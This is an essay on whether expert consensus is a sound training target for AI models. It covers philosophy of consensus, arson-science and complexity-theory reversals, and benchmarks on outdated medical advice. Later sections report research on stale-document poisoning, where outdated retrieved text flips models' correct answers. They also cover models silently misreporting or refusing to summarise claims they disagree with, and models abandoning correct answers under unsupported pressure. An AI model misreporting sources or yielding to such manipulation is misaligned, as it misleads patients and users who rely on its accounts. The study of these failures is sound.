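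Unanimous agreement is much stronger evidence when the experts judge independently. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and each expert is right 70 percent of the time. If eleven independent experts agree, the odds that they are right are about 11,000 to 1. If all eleven repeat the same textbook, the odds are only 7 to 3. The votes look identical in both cases, so a developer can't tell from a file of preferences which odds apply. Lyu and colleagues, for example, used three physicians per question. A majority of three independent judges with the same 70 percent accuracy is right 78 percent of the time, but physicians who trained on the same guidelines will do less well than that on questions where the guidelines are wrong.

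Asking one model the same question eleven times and taking the majority answer removes some random variation, but it is not equivalent to consulting eleven independent experts.

### Miller's conditions

Scientists read each other's papers, so we can't expect their opinions to be completely independent. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller works out what to require instead. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had proposed that a second expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's followers would agree either way, so having more of them adds no evidence. Miller objects that people who argue with each other and divide up the work often reach better conclusions than people working alone, even though their opinions aren't independent. People working in isolation can also agree for incompatible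 reasons.

Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, applied the test to groups rather than individuals. He treats a consensus as evidence of truth only if it is large, uncoerced and too varied for a shared interest, ideology or bias to explain it. Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko fails this test because his opponents risked the Gulag. Miriam Solomon had already argued that even varied groups can converge on a falsehood, because they may favour the same theory for different bad reasons. Tucker thought this unlikely. If three groups each have a 60 percent chance of being drawn to a theory by their own bias, and those biases operate independently, the chance that all three are drawn to it is 0.6³, or about 22 percent, and it shrinks with each group added. The chance is higher if one group adopts the theory partly because another has.

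Miller finds Tucker's reply to Solomon unsuccessful and offers a different test. A consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and three conditions together make it the best explanation:

- **Social calibration.** The parties use the same standards of evidence, the same formal language and the same basic picture of what they are studying. Delegates at the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, on one account that Miller cites, agreed on a text partly because terms such as "family planning" could mean different things to different delegations.
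- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Varied lines of evidence all seem to point the same way.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree are socially varied.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Together they are meant to rule out other explanations for the agreement, such as a lucky guess, a shared bias, or a decision to present a united front. Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. Its geneticists disagreed widely about safe doses but hid this, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject and partly because they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. So Miller treats consensus as a position that a group accepts, which individual members may privately doubt. If Bennett Holman's history is right, the conference on heart-rhythm drugs fits this description well.

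The condition that evidence be varied is the most useful one for a developer, provided that "varied" means the lines of evidence could go wrong in different ways. A count of papers would have made the evidence for hormone therapy look strong, but most of the observational studies that favoured it shared the same flaw, so they could all mislead in the same direction. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is stronger because population studies, animal experiments and the chemistry of smoke agree, and it is hard to think of one mistake that would produce all three results.

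### The record of past errors

A broader objection would apply even to a consensus that passes Miller's test. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including those of phlogiston, the ether and caloric (an invisible fluid that was supposed to be heat). He guessed that for every successful past theory whose central objects scientists still believe in, one could find half a dozen whose objects they don't. The resulting argument, which philosophers call the pessimistic induction, is that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably will too.

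Laudan's list of counterexamples works well against the inference from a theory's success to its truth. It is much weaker as an estimate of how much current science will fail, because he picked the examples to show failure, and such a list can't give a failure rate. The count also depends on what "false" means. Miller points out that Newton's mechanics is strictly false, yet engineers still use it for bridges and satellites, and its equations follow from Einstein's at low speeds. A model trained on Newton would have given good answers to almost every practical question. In the terms used for medicine, theories in much of physics have been replaced more than reversed.

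Vickers (2022) argues in *What is future-proof science?* that some claims are safe from being overturned and that outsiders can identify them without examining the evidence. To count as future-proof, a claim must be one that at least 95 percent of a large, international and diverse research community is willing to call a scientific fact. Vickers maintains that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. In a shorter essay, *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers concedes that many twentieth-century scientists fiercely opposed continental drift. But the opposition was strongest in the United States, and geologists who worked in the southern hemisphere were often sympathetic, so the rejection of drift would probably not have met the requirement of international agreement.

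The strength of a perfect record depends on how many claims it covers. If 300 independent claims had met Vickers's test and none had later been overturned, a standard statistical bound would put the failure rate below 1 percent. Nobody has such a list, and scientific communities as large and international as Vickers requires are mostly a product of the last century, so there has been limited time for their claims to be overturned. When a claim is overturned, a defender of the test might also decide afterwards that the community was not diverse enough. Even so, the test seems a good reason to let a model state plainly that smoking causes lung cancer.

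It offers much less protection to medical advice. Doctors can agree almost unanimously on a recommendation without regarding the claim behind it as a fact. If someone had asked paediatricians in 2001 whether it was a scientific fact that avoiding peanuts prevents allergy, many would probably have called the advice a precaution. Few of the thousands of criteria in a medical rubric come with a survey that asks, as Vickers wants, whether experts consider the underlying claim a scientific fact.

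### Allowing for a reversal in advance

A developer who expects some advice to be reversed doesn't have to wait for the reversal before adjusting the model's confidence. Probability theory requires that confidence today equal the average of the confidence levels that might follow, weighted by how likely each one is:

confidence now = q · r + (1 − q) · s

Here q is the chance of bad news, r is the confidence that would remain after it, and s is the confidence otherwise.

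Suppose a model is 0.8 confident that a treatment works, and there is a 25 percent chance of a trial that would cut its confidence to 0.2. If s is the model's confidence when no such trial appears, then 0.8 = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × s, which gives s = 1.0. The model would have to become certain that the treatment works if no such trial appeared. Hardly any medical evidence justifies certainty, so 0.8 is too high. If the absence of such a trial would justify only 0.9, the right figure today is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A model that started at 0.9 would need s to be 1.13, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

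The case is worse if there may be no trial. Say there is an even chance that anyone runs one, and an even chance that it goes badly if they do, which again makes 25 percent. If nobody runs it, nobody learns anything, and confidence stays where it was. So the confidence levels after a bad trial and a good one must average out to today's figure by themselves. With 0.2 after a bad trial and 0.95 after a good one, that figure is 0.575. (This assumes that the decision to run a trial is not itself a sign of doubt, which it often is.)

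Confidence can still fall sharply. Before the heart-rhythm trial, a careful doctor could have been 0.8 confident in the drugs and dropped to nearly zero afterwards, because even a well-calibrated person is wrong about one in five of the claims they hold at 0.8 confidence. A fall breaks the rule only if one could have predicted it on average. The rule also doesn't justify discounting every claim equally, because the surveyed reversal rates describe only the practices that researchers chose to test. The discount has to depend on whether the evidence for the particular claim is a surrogate outcome, whether a trial is under way, and what specialists expect from it.

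Training a model on experts' majority votes keeps widening the gap between the scores it gives the majority's answer and the alternative, no matter how likely the experts would have said a reversal was.

### Fire investigators and the signs of arson

For much of the twentieth century, American fire investigators learned to recognise arson from marks left in a burned building. They took crazed glass, which is covered in a web of fine cracks, as a sign that a fire had heated unusually fast, which suggested petrol or another accelerant. They interpreted large shiny blisters on charred wood the same way. They thought irregular, puddle-shaped burns on the floor showed where someone had poured the liquid. Investigators taught these signs to apprentices and testified to them in court.

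In 1977 a survey for the US Law Enforcement Assistance Administration collected the signs of arson that practising investigators relied on, and warned that they had received little or no scientific testing. The warning did little to slow their spread. A federal handbook published in 1980 repeated several of the signs, and investigators could then cite the handbook. An outsider would have seen experienced investigators in many cities agreeing with each other and with a government handbook, when most of that agreement came from the same untested lore.

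Experiments eventually settled the matter. In 1990 a house fire in Jacksonville, Florida, killed six people, and a man who had escaped with his young son faced murder charges. Prosecutors asked the fire investigator John Lentini and others to recreate the fire in a similar house nearby that was due for demolition. The team lit a sofa without using an accelerant, and in under five minutes the room reached flashover, the point at which nearly everything in it that can burn catches fire. The fire left the kind of floor patterns that investigators had taken as signs of poured petrol, and the prosecutors dropped the charges.

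The following year a wildfire destroyed about 3,000 homes in the hills above Oakland, California. Lentini and two colleagues inspected 50 of the houses, where nobody had reason to suspect poured accelerants, and found crazed glass in a dozen. In laboratory tests, fast heating did not craze the glass but spraying water on hot glass did, so crazing was more likely to be a sign of firefighters' water than of an accelerant.

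Even the first premise, that experts do better than other people, was false here on some questions. In a 2005 exercise, instructors let two rooms burn for about two minutes after flashover and asked 53 investigators in which quarter of each room the fire had started. For each room, three of the 53 answered correctly, when guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers.

Fire investigators had little chance to discover this in their ordinary work. Confessions and convictions seemed to confirm their method, but the investigators' own testimony often helped produce them. In 2004 Texas executed Cameron Todd Willingham for a 1991 fire that killed his three daughters. The prosecution at his trial had relied on several of these signs.

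This consensus was weak by Miller's conditions. Investigators shared a vocabulary, but they had one line of evidence, which they had mostly learned from each other. Vickers could fairly answer that they were never a scientific community, but that would not have helped a developer in 1985, who would have looked for arson experts and hired these same people. The useful warning was the sentence in the 1977 survey about the lack of testing. A developer would have had to look for it, because a vote among investigators would not have revealed it.

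### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theoretical computer scientists work very differently from fire investigators. They define their terms exactly and rarely confuse a conjecture with a theorem, but they were still wrong about one of their most useful assumptions.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. 许 (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains it with switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether all the rules can be satisfied at once. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps for n switches, which is far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to try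 every setting but still exponential.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. A stronger version, SETH, states that as the clauses get longer, the time needed gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ.

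In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^O( n · log log n / √(log n) )

The multiplier of n in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, so no fixed c can hold and the hypothesis is false. But the multiplier shrinks so slowly that 3-SAT is no easier in practice than it was in September. With logarithms to base 2, and taking the constant hidden in the O as 1, the multiplier is still 0.97 for a million switches. The 1985 method has a multiplier of 0.69, and the new bound doesn't beat that until n is about 2⁸⁶.

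Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argues that researchers can't simply stay agnostic about questions that may take decades to resolve, and that too much scepticism also slows science down. Much of the evidence for the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was that many capable people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. But they had similar training and used similar tools, so their failures were not independent, and a thousand of them may have been no stronger evidence than a few independent ones. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that within a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof only 18 pages long, which means that earlier researchers had missed a short argument. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves.

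Some experts had been less sure. In his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from about 2014, Ryan Williams, now at MIT, said he believed SETH was false and called this "the minority opinion". He later published numerical odds for major open problems. According to Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), they included a 20 percent chance that P = NP, which would mean that 3-SAT and thousands of related problems have fast algorithms. Since ETH would imply that P and NP differ, anyone who accepts those odds can give ETH at most an 80 percent chance. Fortnow, who wrote the post, thought the 20 percent was "nearly 20% too high". Williams warned, in a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, that the numbers were not rigorous and that their order mattered more than their size.

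Published odds like these are rare, and a developer could have used them. A model trained to give ETH a probability of at most 80 percent would have been wrong in October 2026 without being badly calibrated, whereas a model trained on a majority vote of complexity theorists would have been nearly certain that ETH was true.

Fortnow's 2018 post also makes a good argument for the other side, that people who cite past surprises ignore the vast majority of theorems that turned out as everyone expected. The autumn of 2026 brought an example of each. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a proof that ruled out a class of quantum speedups most researchers had never believed in. But the consensus on matrix multiplication turned out to be wrong. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and Scott Aaronson's colleagues often expressed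 extreme confidence that ω was 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had doubted his colleagues, but only because, as he explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), "there was no strong argument for ω=2 either".

ETH did limited damage because researchers had stated their results as conditional on it. Fortnow lists several theorems of the form "if ETH is true, then...". One concerns the clique problem, which asks for the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. If ETH is true, solving it for n points takes time exponential in n. The proof converts 3-SAT puzzles into clique problems, so a fast method for cliques would give a fast method for 3-SAT. That conversion still works and the theorem is still true, but it no longer gives any reason to think that the clique problem is hard.

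Consider two answers that a model might have learned before October 2026. "Assuming ETH, the clique problem takes exponential time" is still correct. "The clique problem takes exponential time" has lost its support, although it could still be true, since a false assumption can have true consequences. The difference is two words, and a grader in a hurry might well have preferred the shorter answer. (How a rubric can record such a dependency is a matter for the section on reward models.)

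The algorithm also doesn't show that hard problems in general have become easier. Fortnow notes that it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because converting that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best method still takes about 2ⁿ steps, and P versus NP is still open. A model that learned "AI has shown that these problems are easy" would be overgeneralizing, like the doctors who stopped giving flecainide to any patient.

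### Whose consensus counts

Each field discussed so far has had an identifiable majority view. In the United States, official statements about vaccines began to diverge from the views of professional societies in 2025, and by the end of that year the two differed widely.

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines and appointed new ones. In November the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. It now called the claim that vaccines do not cause autism not evidence-based, arguing that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. The American Academy of Pediatrics rejected the change. Because of an agreement with the chairman of the Senate health committee, the page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. A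 program that collected only headings would have missed the CDC's change of position.

No study can rule out every possible effect, so no claim of safety could meet the CDC's new standard. Studies can, however, limit how large an effect could be. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found that those who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had 0.93 times the rate of autism of those who didn't, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. That vaccine is therefore unlikely to raise the rate of autism by more than about 2 percent. Researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less closely, but that doesn't make the general claim that vaccines don't cause autism an open question.

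No comparable foreign agency had joined the CDC on autism, but competent bodies can differ on the next dispute, which was over the hepatitis B dose at birth. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending the dose for every baby, and to leave the decision to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative. The Academy continued to recommend it for all newborns, partly because tests miss some infected mothers. Britain gives the birth dose only to babies at higher risk and starts everyone else at eight weeks, while the World Health Organization recommends it for all. The answer depends on how common the infection is, how reliably hospitals test mothers and how much weight to give a rare but serious infection.

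A developer who takes training targets directly from official guidance would have adopted both changes automatically. Deferring to professional societies instead would have worked better here, but it is not a safe general rule. Medicare, a government programme, was right to refuse to pay for the Wingspan brain stent outside a trial when some specialists were keen to use it. Professional societies also have members whose income depends on particular treatments.

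When an official position changes, new trials or new data are a reason to revise a model's view of the facts, but new committee members are not. The model still needs to know what the committee now recommends, since that can affect what insurers cover and what schools require. Between October and December 2025, the official position changed a good deal while expert consensus changed very little. A grader given only the training target "consistent with current guidance" has to guess whether it refers to the expert consensus or the official position.

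### When AI overturns the consensus

For at least some questions in mathematics, expert agreement is no longer the best standard available. Until recently, it seemed safe to assume that a model couldn't do better than the experts unaided. In early October 2026, a model rewarded for agreeing with complexity theorists would have been penalized for calling the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) false, and by the end of the month it would have been penalized for calling it true.

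But the models had help from a proof checker. OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The checker accepts a correct proof even if every expert expected the opposite result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and they want to understand the argument. OpenAI asked Williams to lead that work. According to 许, Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, the two people who had proposed ETH. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before the release.

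Fortnow called ETH "toast" two days after the announcement, but noted that he had not verified the proof himself. Aaronson now assumes that a proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary. The new consensus formed very quickly among people who mostly relied on the same few documents, so by the jury theorem their agreement adds little evidence. This hardly matters here, because anyone who doubts the result can run the checker or read one of the simpler proofs.

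Medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and a model could not have worked out from first principles that feeding infants peanut prevents peanut allergy. Showing that took a five-year trial with 640 infants. So the premise still holds for questions that depend on data nobody has collected. It is weaker where the data exist and the experts haven't acted on them. In 2010, a model that gave more weight to the COURAGE trial than to cardiologists' habits would have given better advice about stents than many cardiologists did. Scores on expert-written tests won't reveal this ability. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored above physicians on HealthBench Professional by meeting criteria that other physicians had written, and a correct answer that contradicted the consensus would have lost points.

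A developer can't simply reward dissent, because a model that departs from medical consensus will often be wrong, and a patient can't easily tell a discovery from an error. A departure is worth considering when the model supports it with something other people can check, such as a proof or a named trial and the outcome it measured. Otherwise, the model should give the experts' answer, with confidence that reflects how they came to agree.

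The experts may soon be less independent of the models. If physicians consult the same chatbot before they write a rubric, some of their agreement will come from the chatbot, and a developer who trains the next model on that rubric will count the chatbot's answer several times.

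## What models do with advice that has been overturned

A model can get the question of when to feed infants peanut wrong in three ways. It can tell a parent to avoid peanut because that advice appeared many times in the text it learned from. It can read a report of the LEAP trial that the parent pasted into the conversation and still give the old advice, or mix it with the new. Or it can correctly recommend feeding peanut early and then back down when the parent replies that an allergist disagrees.

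Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. A model trained to change its answer more readily may accept the trial's result, but a mistaken allergist will also more easily talk it out of good advice.

How to stop a model from repeating overturned advice depends on where the model learned it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In alignment training, developers then teach it to give the kinds of answers that experts prefer or that rubrics and reward models score highly. If the old advice comes from the pretraining text, the model could keep repeating it even after a developer corrects every rubric.

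### Repeating old advice from memory

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews and updates many of them as new trials appear. In 2011 its reviewers thought there was too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) turned Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 into 16,501 questions, each with a verdict that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once and had changed its verdict on 512 of them.

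Eight models answered those 512 questions without any documents to consult, and gave the outdated verdict between 32 and 41 percent of the time. Random guessing would give the outdated verdict a third of the time. Against the newest verdicts, the models' macro F1 ranged from 26 to 35 out of 100, and random guessing would score about 33. The models did badly on the questions, but these results are weak evidence that the models remembered the old verdicts.

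Only 115 of the 512 changes were direct contradictions, in which the verdict switched between "supported" and "refuted". In 237 cases Cochrane moved from insufficient evidence to a definite verdict, and in 160 it moved the other way.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, give better evidence that models retain old guidance. They matched successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and used a language model to write 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question in this test, TempoMed-Bench, offers the current advice, the old advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7 percent of the time, the old advice 15.1 percent and the two wrong answers together 2.9 percent. It chose the old advice about ten times as often as each wrong answer, on average.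 Some of that difference may arise because real recommendations sound more plausible than invented ones, but a model that retained none of the old guidance would probably have spread its errors more evenly.

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The decline began well before the cutoff.

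A smaller study seems to contradict this. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* compared models on 363 questions about treatment advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of a COVID-19 guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training text ended before the newer version appeared, did much worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which all scored above 90 percent. The study attributes the gap to fresher training data, but Llama 3.3 70B is also a newer model than Llama 2 13B and five times the size.

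Both findings can be true. A model can't have learned a guideline written after its training cutoff, so the cutoff will matter a great deal for a single guideline on a new disease. But a guideline written before the cutoff may still appear only a few times in the training text. People had discussed COVID-19 treatment widely by 2023, while a revised guideline on a less prominent disease might have appeared on only a handful of pages.

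Guan and colleagues then asked about the older guidelines by name and year. The models' accuracy on these historical questions was only 25 to 54 percent of their accuracy on the current ones, which suggests that they were not just repeating old advice. A model may have learned both recommendations without learning when each applied. To test this, the team asked whether a statement matched the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at the right year for only 3.6 percent of the questions, and its answers fluctuated irregularly for 78 percent. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, agreed with both the old and the new statement in every year for 53 percent of the questions.

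*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency to agree with everything. Its test, DriftMedQA, also known as ConflictMedQA, is built from 195 pairs of recommendations drawn mostly from HIV and diabetes guidelines. The researchers wrote the "outdated" half of each pair themselves, to be incompatible with the current advice. They then used language models to write 4,290 patient scenarios based on the pairs and tested seven models on them.

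| Model | Endorsed the current advice | Rejected the altered advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 40% |

On a test of current advice alone, Qwen2.5-72B would have ranked above GPT-4o, but a model that agreed with every statement would have scored 100 percent. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80 percent of the altered advice. The experiment shows that a model's endorsement of the right advice is poor evidence that it would reject the wrong advice. It can't show that models retain superseded guidance, because the researchers invented the outdated recommendations.

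### Failing to use new evidence

The obvious remedy for a model's outdated knowledge is to give it the new guidance when it answers. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, tested this on seven Gemini models. The researchers wrote 630 patient scenarios about advice that BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. Without help, the models followed the revised advice in 70.9 percent of cases on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised text raised it by 15.0 points. When the researchers supplied the superseded text instead, every model did worse than it had with no text.

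Search may help so little because it returns old pages along with new ones. Guan and colleagues saw this when they gave GPT-5 two sets of research tools. One raised its accuracy on current advice from 79.7 to 85.3 percent, but the other lowered it to 76.6 percent. In one failure they examined, the model found the right guideline but answered wrongly after a web search added other documents.

Even when given the revised text, the Gemini models departed from the new advice about 14 percent of the time. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in this situation more closely. Its test, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, taken from guideline histories that Guan and colleagues assembled. The model receives the old recommendation, its year and the relevant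 evidence from the new guideline, with a prompt to update the recommendation. GPT-5 then judges whether the answer recognises the change, whether it is clinically correct and whether it incorporates every clinically important part of the change.

A model that was given the 2017 US guidance on peanut and answered "introduce peanut early" would have recognised the change. But to incorporate it fully, the model would also have to state that infants with severe eczema or egg allergy should start at four to six months, and that some of them need an allergy test first.

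| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it | Gap between first and last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% | 36.7 points |

All 14 models recognised changes in advice more often than they fully incorporated them. Some gap is inevitable, because an answer can recognise a change without fully incorporating it but can hardly incorporate a change without recognising it. The size of the gap also depends on how many details the grader requires. The results for clinical correctness are easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, still gave a clinically incorrect answer about one time in twelve, despite having the right evidence and instructions to update the advice.

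Two surgeons checked 300 answers and found a similar pattern. They judged that 144 left out or distorted part of the change. They rated 61 of those clinically wrong and the other 83 incomplete but still consistent with the new guidance.

Few of these failures involved superseded content, which Qwen3-4B wrongly kept in only 5.9 percent of its answers. When Zeng and colleagues told it to give the new evidence priority, that figure fell to 4.3 percent, but the share of answers that fully incorporated the change barely moved. The model mostly left out qualifications, such as which patients the new advice covers. It kept old content most often when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, in 10.7 percent of those cases compared with 3.0 percent for newly added recommendations. A model needs to incorporate such changes for its confidence to follow the evidence.

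Retrieved documents can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked each model the question alone and kept only the cases it answered correctly. They then asked again with one short statement of the old position, taken from an official source.

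When the outdated text had a neutral heading that gave the document's year, it overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's. These figures rose to 66 and 75 percent when the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. The higher figures are less alarming because the models were doing what the prompt asked. The neutral condition is closer to ordinary use, but each of its figures is based on only about 50 questions. Strong models are also vulnerable, as GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly by itself but got 74 of them wrong after reading one outdated document.

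The models followed the document in 97 to 100 percent of trials when it was current. The much lower scores on ChronoEvo don't contradict this, because Ahmed and colleagues asked only which of two positions the model took, while Zeng and colleagues checked every qualification.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can tell when a document has expired. For 50 of the reversals, they kept the document the same and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the advice was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The dates alone changed the models' answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on all 50 questions. Llama 3.1 70B switched on 47 when the statement was in prose and on all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

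A publication date is therefore a poor substitute for an explicit end date. But an end date helps only once someone knows it, and nobody could have put one on the peanut advice in 2000.

### Changing what a document claims

These experiments suggest that models defer to documents too readily, but models sometimes do the opposite. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents and asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise them. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study at several institutions. In each pair, one document makes a claim that models accept and the other makes a conflicting claim in the same format. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate note of disagreement.

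Every model was less faithful to documents it disagreed with. The gap in faithfulness was 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models softened "confirmed" to "claims" and some refused the task. The worst failure was a summary that reported the opposite of the document's conclusion without mentioning the change.

Many of the conflicting claims were false or harmful, including health misinformation, and few people would object if a model told the reader so. But a large study that overturns a consensus also contradicts what the model has learned. A report of the LEAP trial would have done this for a model whose training text ended in 2014. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test true findings that overturned a consensus, so nobody knows how often a model would distort one.

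The risk probably depends on how confident the model is in the old view. The gap was close to zero for political, moral and unsettled scientific claims, about which models are not confident. If the same holds for medicine, training a model to be nearly certain of a majority's answer would make it more likely to misreport a trial that refutes that answer. The documents in the study by Ahmed and colleagues stated formerly official positions, which may be why models accepted them so easily.

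### Giving up correct advice under pressure

A patient may tell a chatbot that a specialist disagrees with it without offering any evidence. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) measured how models respond to unsupported disagreement. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions on biomedical research, scientific claims and contracts, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. After the model answered, a second prompt told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, without giving a reason. One version left the other assistant anonymous, and another described it as "specialized" in the field, so the "expert" was another AI system rather than a person.

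Whether a model gains by reconsidering depends on which answers it changes. Let a be the share of its first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that it reverses and b the share of wrong answers that it reverses. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer always makes it right, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·b − a·h

The first term is what the model gains by correcting mistakes and the second is what it loses by abandoning right answers. The change is positive only if

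b / h > a / (1 − a)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If it then reverses 10 percent of its right answers, it loses 90, so it must correct more than 90 of its 100 wrong answers to improve its accuracy. It must reverse wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones, because it starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. This ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy, reaching 19 at 95 percent.

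The requirement is stricter when a question has more than two possible answers, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another. If only half of the wrong answers it changes become right, a model that starts at 90 percent accuracy needs a ratio above 18.

| Model | First answers right | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
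| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
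| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

In these results, the other assistant was a specialist. The last four models answered a smaller set of 250 questions with different prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the rest. Every model reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, but the difference was large enough to improve accuracy only for Claude Opus 4.8. That model reversed only seven answers, which limited how much accuracy it could lose. Four of the reversals were helpful and three were harmful, which is too few to show that it can tell good objections from bad ones.

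GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 changed so many right answers to wrong ones that their accuracy would have fallen even if they had corrected every original mistake. For every 100 questions, GPT-4o-mini first answered 87 correctly and then changed about 15 of those answers to wrong ones, but it had only 13 wrong answers to correct.

The specialist label accounted for only some of the right answers that models abandoned. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9 percent of its right answers with the label and 10.0 percent without it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned slightly fewer with the label. To better isolate the label's effect, Tang and Lin gave the anonymous and specialist assistants the same argument. The label then raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and by an average of 2.0 points across the four newer models.

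The wording around the disagreement also affected how often models changed their answers. When the prompt added that the specialist "may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate fell from 7.8 to 1.4 percent. In another test, three models received an instruction to change their answers only if the passage supported the change. Harmful reversals fell from 171 to 76, and helpful ones rose from 39 to 45. The instruction helped less when the other assistant gave an argument, and it can't help when the passage itself is out of date.

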